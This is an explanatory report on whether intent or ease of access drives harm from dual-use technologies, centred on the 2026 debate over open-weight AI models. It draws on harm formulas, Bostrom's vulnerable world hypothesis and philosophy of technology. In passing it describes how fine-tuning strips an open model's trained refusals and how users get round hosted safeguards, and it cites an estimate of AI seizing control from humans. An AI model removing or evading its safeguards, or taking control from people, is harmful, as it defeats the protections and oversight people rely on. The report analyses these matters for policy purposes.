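# User intent or ease of access: what determines the harm a dual-use technology does, from gunpowder to open AI models

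## The two claims and the terms they use

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Gunpowder breaks rock in quarries and fires bullets. Nuclear fission heats the water in power stations and has destroyed two cities. An artificial-intelligence (AI) model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them. People who study dual-use technologies disagree about what determines the harm these technologies do. Some say it is the users' intentions. Others say much depends on how easily people can obtain the technology, whatever most of them intend.

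In 2026 this became a practical dispute about AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and its release prompted dozens of technology companies to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well a model finds known security flaws, ahead of leading models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and opened it to everyone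 later.

By the end of September Anthropic had published a report that called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who wants the United States to build more open models. Both men have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on. The same summary reports that the eight strongest models on one widely used ranking are all closed, with open ones a few months behind. That delay is the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given kind of task.

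### The argument from use and the argument from access

According to the argument from use, a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, so its safety depends on what its users intend. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, uses the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb (quoted in Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*). Nobody can tell which by examining the motor. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written against the Californian AI bill SB 1047, Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models, a point he credits to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This reasoning arguably fits AI better than motors, because a model is more general and its developer cannot list its uses in advance. If, as Ng estimates, the beneficial uses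 vastly outnumber the harmful ones, a limit on the model falls mostly on people who were doing nothing wrong. A rule about medical devices or lending software can aim at the harm itself, and in a statement to the US Senate Ng urged legislators to regulate AI application by application. The columnist Yossi Mekelberg makes a moral version of the argument in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, writing that technology is "socially, morally and ethically neutral" and that the people who invent, introduce and regulate it decide whether it does good or harm.

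The argument from access holds that making a technology easier to obtain changes how much harm people do with it, even if nobody's intentions change. Some people, perhaps very few, would do harm with a technology if they could get it, and cost, lack of skill and fear of discovery stop many of them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers adds further obstacles, because it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Publishing the weights removes those obstacles for everyone at once, and the publisher cannot reverse it. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, said that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones for these reasons, whether they come from China or anywhere else. An attacker who relied on a company's model had to expose his targets and methods to that company. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*,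 the security researcher Joshua Saxe says he thinks this held many attackers back until GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, let them avoid it. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. The argument requires only that some would-be misusers exist and that the obstacles were stopping them, so it can hold even if most users mean no harm and the technology is not morally bad.

### What "dual use" covers

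In the narrow sense used in export-control law, "dual use" describes goods and knowledge with both civil and military applications, and officials use this definition to decide which shipments need a licence. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since the Manhattan Project used it to build a bomb and power stations use it to generate electricity. In the broad sense, "dual use" describes any technology that people can use for good or bad ends, military or not. The broad sense suits the debate over AI better, because much of the worry concerns criminals, terrorists and private individuals.

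Taken literally, though, the broad sense includes kitchen knives. Biologists faced this problem in the 2000s, when they had to decide which experiments on dangerous viruses deserved special review. They settled on research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The US government also narrowed the term for AI. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on communications policy. It uses a definition from a 2023 presidential order, under which a dual-use foundation model is a large model, with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or the economy,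 or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make or acquire biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

This definition depends on what a model can do or could easily be made to do, not on what anyone has done with it. A model meets it even if its developer has added safeguards. Z.ai used the word in much the same way when it wrote, in an announcement that traeai quotes, that the abilities of GLM-5.3 "create clear dual-use risks", since the skill that lets a defender find a weakness early is also useful to an attacker.

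### Code, weights and the cost of running a model

In ordinary software, the source code, the text that programmers write, is nearly the whole product, so anyone who has a web browser's source code can build the browser and use it. An AI model has more parts. The architecture is a fairly short program that specifies the long series of calculations by which the model turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they hold what the model has learned. The training code is the program that produced the weights by running enormous quantities of training data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Once training ends, anyone with the weights, the architecture and a computer can use the model without the training code or data.

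Publishing the code is quite different from publishing the weights, because someone who receives only the code still has to collect the data and pay for the training. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, on 28.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A long question and its answer come to a few thousand tokens, so the training run processed several billion times as much text as one such exchange. Someone who receives the weights avoids that whole expense. Amodei says of open-weight models that "they don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them", where compute means computing power. This is why he calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

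| What the developer provides | What the recipient can do | What the recipient still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Send requests and read answers, on the developer's terms | A subscription or a fee per use |
| Training code only | Train a similar model | Data and a full training run |
| Weights | Run the model and alter it | Computing power to run it |
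| Weights, training code and data | Run the model, alter it, or rebuild it from scratch | Computing power to run it, and a full training run for anyone who rebuilds it |

Anyone can download the strongest open models, but running them can still be expensive, and not everyone can do it at home. OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng* recounts that some years ago Ng turned off his laptop's WiFi in front of a journalist and had a small model from the French company Mistral answer questions from the hard disk. Raffi Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counts two million open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and says that many run on a laptop. Kimi K3, however, has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, around a hundred times what a good laptop holds. People who want to run a model of that size have to own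 or rent data-centre equipment. NTIA noted in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which the law can act on.

A hosted model, also called a closed model, stays on servers that its developer controls. Users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Harsh Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car without being allowed to look at the engine.

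"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although companies often use them interchangeably. Z.ai, for example, lets anyone download the weights of GLM-5, even for commercial use, but has not disclosed its training data or method. Outsiders can therefore run and modify the model but cannot reproduce it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" for such releases because "open source" overstates how transparent they are. Standards groups have not agreed how much of the training process a developer must disclose for a model to count as open source, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. For questions of harm, the weights matter most, because a would-be misuser wants a working model and has little reason to care whether he could rebuild it.

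Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, and a government might do so to improve its command of a minority language. NTIA found that customising a model this way takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a model's abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the new model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back its weights for safety testing.

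Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Others run on the developer's servers, such as request filters, usage monitoring and account bans. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove those by fine-tuning. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*) that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can take a model home and do as they please with it. This is slightly overstated, because refusals still stop people who don't bother to remove them. NTIA pointed out that users also get around the safeguards on hosted models, by wording requests cleverly or by fine-tuning the models through the programming interface, but it judged that open-weight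 models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

### Blame and quantity

Despite the heated debate of 2026, the two sides agree on several points. Ng accepts that no one knows how to ensure that a model cannot be adapted to harmful uses, and that no known defence stops fine-tuning from removing an open model's refusals. The companies' July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), states that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models. Yet Ng concludes from these facts that lawmakers should leave the technology alone and regulate its applications, while Amodei concludes that governments should require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release.

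They can do so partly because they address different questions. Suppose that a thousand people in some country would break into a hospital's computers for ransom if they knew how, and that ten of them do know how. A capable model then becomes freely available, and ninety more gain the ability. The argument from use is a good guide to who is to blame for each break-in, which is the person who chose to commit it, not the model. But it is almost no help in predicting how many hospitals will suffer a break-in this year, because the number of people able to attack rose tenfold without anyone's intentions changing.

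Even if technology is neutral, releasing it may do harm. A rise in harm after a release doesn't show that the publisher is to blame, because blame also depends on what the publisher could foresee, what good the release did and what others would have done anyway. Even when these questions are kept separate, some disagreement about facts remains. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never among them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports another argument from supporters of open weights, that when AI is outlawed "only outlaws will have AI". People who make these arguments accept that access matters but deny that one more release changes it much. Their claims are about marginal harm, the harm a release adds to what would have occurred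 without it, and could be true of one model and false of the next.

That calculation also has to include intent, measured by how many people want to misuse the technology. If nobody in a population does, a release adds no deliberate harm, however easy it makes access, and a rule does little if it binds only people who were never going to misuse anything. Amodei makes this point against the proposal to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The rest of this report measures harm by the number and seriousness of harmful acts, and examines how much of it depends on what people intend.

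## How intent and ease of access combine to produce harm

The harm that people deliberately do with a technology in a given year depends on four quantities: N, the number of people able to obtain it; m, the share of them who would try to misuse it; s, the chance that an attempt succeeds; and D, the average damage from a success. Expected harm, H, is their product:

H = N × m × s × D

The expected harm, H, is the average over many similar years, and the harm in any one year can be far above or below it. For simplicity, the formula allows each misuser one attempt a year.

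Because the factors multiply, expected harm is zero if any factor is zero. Otherwise, a change in any factor changes expected harm in the same proportion. If ten times as many people can obtain a technology and nothing else changes, expected harm rises tenfold, and cutting the share of would-be misusers by nine-tenths would exactly cancel the rise. Harm therefore depends on both intent and access, much as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width.

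Risk analysts already use formulas of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated every factor with and without AI and calculated how much each contributed to the change. With the AI available in 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No factor was the main cause in every scenario, and a factor that was crucial in one often mattered little in another. The figures are uncertain, because nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, on ransomware, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. For the scenario that both estimated, the humans expected a much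 larger increase, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### An invented example and its correction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one million people can obtain a technology, that 1 in 100,000 of them tries to misuse it each year, and that 2% of attempts succeed. Ten people try each year, and the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the owner then releases the technology so that 100 million people can obtain it, and nobody's intentions change, a thousand people try each year and the expected number of successes is 20 a year, a hundred times as many.

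This exaggerates the effect of the release, because it treats the first million as a random sample of the 100 million. People who want to commit a crime with a tool try harder to get it than people who are merely curious. They pay more, lie about who they are, or buy a stolen copy. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 would-be misusers already had access and together succeeded 6 times a year. The release then adds 14 successes a year, raising the total from 6 to 20 rather than from 0.2 to 20.

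| Invented case | People with access | Would-be misusers among them | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, if misusers seek access no harder than others | 1 million | 10 | 0.2 |
| Before release, if 300 misusers get in anyway | 1 million | 300 | 6 |
| After release | 100 million | 1,000 | 20 |

In the formula, the correction applies to m, the share of people with access who are misusers. Before the release, m is 300 in a million, thirty times the rate in the whole population. The release multiplies N, the number of people with access, by 100 and divides m by 30, so harm rises only to about 3.3 times its earlier level. m can therefore fall steeply without anyone's intentions changing. When a publisher points out that only a tiny share of an open model's users misuse it, that share may be small only because so many harmless people have gained access.

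The 300 are probably also more skilled than the 700 whom the obstacles kept out. If they succeed 5% of the time and the others 1%, removing the obstacles increases successes from 15 to 22, or by less than half. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* similarly says that scientists can share easily discovered information about dangerous biology widely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because such people already know it or will work it out. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, it says, publicising even easily rediscovered information can be risky. The effect of a release therefore depends on how many would-be misusers still lack the technology, which can't be inferred from their total number.

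### Rare but very large harms

For frequent and fairly small harms, such as card fraud, the expected number is a good guide to the actual number. If attempts are independent and an average of 20 succeed each year, the number of successes will be between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. Police forces and insurers can plan for that, and they will soon notice if the average is rising.

Some harms are so large that a single one would be a catastrophe, and then people mostly want to know whether it will happen at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

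P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person makes one independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 1% after 10 attempts and 9.5% after 100. It reaches 50% at 693 attempts and 63% at 1,000. The expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is one, but the probability of at least one is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 include two or more successes and others none. The probability rises only because more people try, since each person is still almost certain to fail and the later ones are no more malicious or capable than the first ten.

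This also limits what anyone can learn from a period without disasters. Ten attempts at these odds have a 99 percent chance of causing no disaster, so a decade without one under restricted access is weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred times as many attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones may not be. A failed attempt can alert the police, which lowers the next person's odds of success, and a successful one can teach imitators.

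### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes this reasoning to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough.

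In Bostrom's story, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students and lecturers it shut out would have guessed the reason. If it had confiscated glass, fragments would have remained everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to "see what would happen" destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without electricity or glass. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

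The people in this story have the same range of motives as people in the real world, and only the difficulty of making a bomb differs. Bostrom calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He says it almost follows from the law of large numbers that some of them would use such a bomb, since any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. No single person has to be able to end civilisation, because hundreds of people each destroying a city would have much the same result.

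Bostrom says the world has a "Type-1 vulnerability" if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, make its devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Greater ease of use can make up for less destructiveness, and the reverse. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a germ able to kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because the weapon would be just as easy to make but far more destructive.

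In his account, disaster doesn't require wide access. A "Type-2a" vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating, for instance when a state could escape retaliation by launching its nuclear weapons first. Here N is a handful of governments and m is large, because ordinary fear of the enemy is motive enough.

The wider hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom regards this as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

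*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. This is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already moving towards easy nukes, but it is weaker against Bostrom's conditional claim, since a series dominated by rare events can look flat until the first very large one. The reply's other concern is that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they start from extreme and unlikely scenarios. This criticism is stronger, because measures that might contain easy nukes, such as constant surveillance of everyone, would be absurd for a technology that lets people do only moderate damage with moderate difficulty.

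In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two changes to Bostrom's framework, which he describes as additions more than criticisms. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors. Ćirković finds this crude because new technologies build on existing ones and researchers could map many of the dangerous ones in advance. He also argues that membership in the apocalyptic residual can change, so policymakers should ask which experiences lead people into it. He points largely to totalitarianism, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death.

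We can't learn from a novel how much liberal politics would reduce the residual, and Ćirković gives no estimate. He is right that m can change, but with a technology as accessible as the imaginary bomb, even a very large reduction might not be enough. If 500 people would each destroy a city, a campaign that dissuaded nine in ten of them would still leave 50. Bostrom sees only limited promise in trying to change people's motives.

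### Skill, malice and opportunity

People who know how to do great harm are rare, and so are people who want to do it. People who are both are rarer still. Among ten million people, suppose that 10,000 have the skill to make some weapon and 100 have the wish to use it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. Now suppose that a tool teaches the skill to a million people. The expected number of people with both rises to 10, although there are still only 100 who wish to use the weapon. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

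How much a tool of this kind matters depends on how many hard steps an attack involves. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compared the biological risk from many people with few resources to that from a few powerful actors. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, with stronger actors more likely to complete each one. In their model, a successful attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. To illustrate, suppose that a weak actor passes each step 20% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one. With six steps, the strong actor is about eight times more likely to be responsible for a success than all the weak ones together. With two steps, the weak ones together are about fifty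 times more likely to be responsible than the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step is the main obstacle, so a tool that helps only with the easy ones changes little. Their model is theoretical and does not measure real attackers.

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, gives numerical estimates for a similar calculation. It covers one scenario, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people of various kinds by the share able to make a virus, the share who would try, the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic and the number of deaths. It also allows for attackers whom the authorities stop. In the model, if future AI systems could coach people in laboratory work and planning and nobody took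 further precautions, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's own range for the 1% figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

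In Righetti's table, the number of people able to do this grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, partly because most of the newcomers come from groups less inclined to try. He estimates that, before AI coaching, someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is ten times as likely to make an attempt in a given year as a science graduate without one. If he is right, skill and the will to misuse it occur together more often than chance would predict. A tool that supplies skill would then still add many dangerous people, but fewer than if the two were unrelated.

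People disagree about why bioterrorism has been so rare. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that it has been rare and weak mostly because the technology is difficult, and that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. A comment under another post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, supports the opposite view. It recalls that the security writer Bruce Schneier ran a contest for terrorist plots that would do great damage cheaply. Entrants thought of plenty, but hardly any real terrorists try to maximise damage in this way. On that view, few people have the necessary malice, and making the tools easier to obtain matters less.

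The record of past attacks does little to settle whether intent or ease of access matters more, because the number of successes depends on both how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds once in ten years. Ten people a year might be trying with a 1% chance each, or a thousand with a 0.01% chance. If a new tool raises everyone's chance to 5%, ten people would succeed once every two years on average, and a thousand would succeed fifty times a year. Failed and abandoned attempts are better evidence because they show more directly how many people try. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. That makes it hard to believe that nobody would try, but two groups are too few to give a rate.

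So far this section has treated m and s as separate, but easier access can itself make people want to misuse a technology. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success may draw in new attackers. If a tool doubles the chance of success and the better odds increase the number of attackers by half, harm triples. Publicity can also draw in attackers. Bostrom thinks that the first attack with an easily made nuclear bomb would give everyone the idea. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* compares this to mass shootings in the United States, and suggests that a few well-publicised incidents of AI-assisted bioterrorism could prompt many more. Righetti includes a similar effect in his estimates, in which AI coaching doubles the share of people outside laboratory biology who would try each year.

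Anyone predicting the effect of a release has to count these extra attacks, whoever is to blame for them, because the new attackers would not have tried without the release.

### Benefits and the break-even point

The formula leaves out the good that people do with a technology. Let b be the average yearly benefit that each well-meaning user gets or creates. There are N × (1 − m) such users, so the technology breaks even when

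N × (1 − m) × b = N × m × s × D

N appears on both sides and cancels. Since m is usually tiny, 1 − m is close to 1, so the condition is roughly b = m × s × D. With the first set of invented numbers, m × s is 1 in 5 million. If each user gains $100 a year, the technology breaks even when a successful misuse does $500 million of damage, whether it has a million users or 100 million. If new users resemble existing ones, wider access increases benefits and harms in the same proportion, so it can't by itself turn a beneficial technology into a harmful one.

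For a decision about release, however, N doesn't cancel so neatly, because the newcomers differ from the people who already had access. In the corrected example, the release brings in 99 million people, who gain $9.9 billion a year, and adds 14 successful misuses. It breaks even if each success does about $707 million of damage. But many of the newcomers might have been able to use a hosted version anyway, and the benefit, like the harm, should include only what the release adds. If that benefit is only $10 a year for each newcomer, the break-even damage falls to about $71 million.

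Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, express the same balance as a Value Ratio. They divide the number of misuses by the number of uses, then multiply the result by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a use. If the Value Ratio is above 1, the technology does more harm than good. They combine it with a Targetedness Ratio, which measures how much a restriction reduces misuse compared with how much it reduces ordinary use. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a technology's harms are a tenth of its benefits, and a rule removes half of the harms and 2% of the benefits. The product is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5, so the rule is worthwhile even though the technology is beneficial overall. An outright ban removes all the harms and all the benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the Value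 Ratio exceeds 1.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the costs and benefits of releasing open-weight models that could give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. It estimates that these models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. The post puts deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million, so a 0.1% chance would give only 30,000 expected deaths, and the higher estimate depends on a higher probability or worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they stayed closed. The post suggests that the ordinary benefits are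 unlikely to be that large.

Yet the post concludes that such releases probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep much more powerful AI under human control and raise public awareness of what AI can do. The post puts the risk that AI takes control from humans at about 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk outweighs many deaths from pandemics. A reader who thinks the risk is negligible can accept every other figure and reach the opposite conclusion. Another commenter disputed the research benefit, saying that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which take longer to become dangerous.

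## The argument that a technology is good or bad according to use

The strictest form of the argument from use, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, holds that a technology has no moral or political value of its own, and that only the ways people use it are good or bad. Boaz Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, while the public and the people who build technology commonly accept it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives its most thorough defence in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014).

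### Pitt's argument, step by step

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which moves them to act. Guns and bridges do not endorse anything or act on preferences, so on this definition the values belong to the people who make and use them.

Pitt then challenges anyone who disagrees to find the value in the object. The blueprint of a bridge contains heights, depths and other numbers, and the bridge consists of brick and paving. He asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also points out that people see different things in the same object. A university's president may see its football stadium as a mark of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium would then contain.

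The first premise of Pitt's argument, as Miller sets it out, is that if artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that people can't do this. The conclusion is that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. Miller illustrates the trivial sense with engineers who must choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper new one. They have to weigh safety against cost to decide how sure they need to be that the new method is safe, and the finished ceiling reflects their decision. But every product of a human decision reflects that decision, so Pitt sees nothing special about technology here.

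Pitt also defends the thesis on moral grounds. He thinks that people who blame machines are trying to escape responsibility, and answers them: "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Miller replies that arms companies use the thesis itself to deny responsibility for what their customers do.

People who apply the argument to AI usually state it more loosely. Mekelberg, for instance, says the choice between good and harm rests partly with inventors and regulators. Ng's claim that safety is a property of applications, not of models, is mainly about what a regulator can foresee. That claim could be false even if Pitt's argument is sound, because an object without values can have predictable effects.

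### Bridges, benches and Kranzberg's law

The best-known objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), he argues that the planner Robert Moses built unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass, which kept black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. If so, the bridges went on excluding people even if no guard or driver shared Moses's views. Historians dispute Winner's account, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument.

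Pitt replies that any racism was Moses's and not a property of the bridges. If bus makers had responded by selling lower, cheaper buses, the same bridges would have stopped nobody. Miller answers that concrete lasts. American opinion moved far from the segregation of Moses's day, but the bridges stayed as low as he had made them. Pitt can accept this and still blame only Moses, but he then has to accept that one person's decision, once built into an object, can affect strangers for decades whatever anyone else intends. The same is true of a decision to publish a model's weights.

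Miller also proposes a test for finding values in objects. He says an artefact embodies a value if it needs some physical feature to serve a purpose that reflects that value, and nobody can give another reasonable justification for the feature. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example, because the bars stop homeless people from sleeping on them. A neutralist could answer that the bars are only evidence of what the designers wanted, and that the bench itself embodies no value.

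Whoever is right about benches, Miller's test gives little reason to call a dual-use technology bad. An AI model's skill at finding software flaws has another obvious justification, since engineers need to repair them. Miller offers the test as one way, possibly among others, to show that a technology isn't neutral, so failing it doesn't prove neutrality. The trained refusals in a model arguably pass the test, since their only purpose is to prevent certain uses. Unlike a bridge, though, they are easy to alter once someone has the weights.

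Miller's most serious example is the Nazi death camps, whose builders designed the furnaces and gas chambers for killing on a vast scale. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later admitted that he had exploited technicians who thought their work was morally neutral. A neutralist can say that the engineers should have refused because they could foresee the use. Miller thinks this reply is too weak because it would leave them weighing the camps' possible good uses against the bad ones. That weighing is grotesque for a death camp, but it is the ordinary way to decide about an AI model that helps both hospitals and thieves. His strongest case therefore doesn't carry over to dual-use technologies.

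Critics of neutrality also quote the historian Melvin Kranzberg, whose first law, published in 1986, reads "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." He explained that technical developments often have consequences "far beyond the immediate purposes" of the devices, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances. In Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, Eric Schatzberg complains that this seems to mean only that actions have unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology is a kind of human action and so is full of human values, good and evil.

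A neutralist can answer both readings fairly easily, by attributing unintended consequences to ignorance and the values in a human action to the people who act. Kranzberg's remark about circumstances is more useful because it means that nobody can work out a technology's effects from its users' purposes alone.

### How a cheaper option changes what people do

*When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow 2014) makes a more damaging objection to the argument from use. David Morrow starts with a version of the thesis that concedes a great deal to its defenders: an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences or act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we may condemn a person merely for having it, as with a wish to hurt the innocent. Even the gas chambers could count as neutral by this standard, since their effects depended on the vicious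 preferences of Hitler and his subordinates. To refute the thesis, Morrow needs cases in which decent people who know what they are doing use an invention and make things worse.

Morrow begins with the economics of choice. An invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, counting time, effort and emotional strain as well as money. He imagines Iris, who lives three hours from New York. She enjoys Broadway shows more than her local theatre, but not enough to spend six hours travelling, so she stays at home. Then a fast train cuts the journey to one hour each way, and she starts going to Broadway. The train changed her choice by shortening the trip, without forcing her to go or altering her tastes.

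The same thing happens in fishing, with worse results. Industrial gear lets crews easily exhaust a large fishery, which they could hardly do with traditional gear. Each crew earns more by catching more, and if the others are already overfishing, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the stock. The stock collapses and everyone ends up poorer, although no crew wanted this and each may have foreseen it. Morrow gives a different kind of example, television, which offers enough immediate pleasure to draw people away from activities that would do them more good in the long run.

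A neutralist can object that selfishness and impatience are vices, so these cases do involve vicious preferences. Morrow first replies that morality can't require people to keep sacrificing their own interests, especially when the sacrifice achieves nothing. He then argues that, even if these failings deserve condemnation, nearly everyone has them. A thesis that holds only for people without such failings is no guide to the real world. Morrow compares blaming the failings to blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to it. The second reply is stronger because it works even for readers who condemn the fishermen.

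Morrow refutes the claim that a technology's bad effects always come from bad or ignorant people. His argument does not refute Pitt's claim that objects contain no values, because a fishing boat can change its owner's choices without containing any values.

His model also applies to deliberate misuse. Morrow suggests treating conscience as a further cost, which a person pays only when acting wrongly. In symbols, a person misuses a technology if

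g − c − k > 0

where g is what the person would gain, c is the cost in money, effort and risk, and k is the pull of conscience. Suppose that three people would each gain 100 from some fraud that costs 70 to carry out, and that their consciences weigh 10, 50 and 90. Only the first commits it, since 100 − 70 − 10 is 20 and the other two results are negative. A new tool then cuts the cost to 40. The second person now comes out ahead by 10 and commits the fraud as well, while the third still doesn't.

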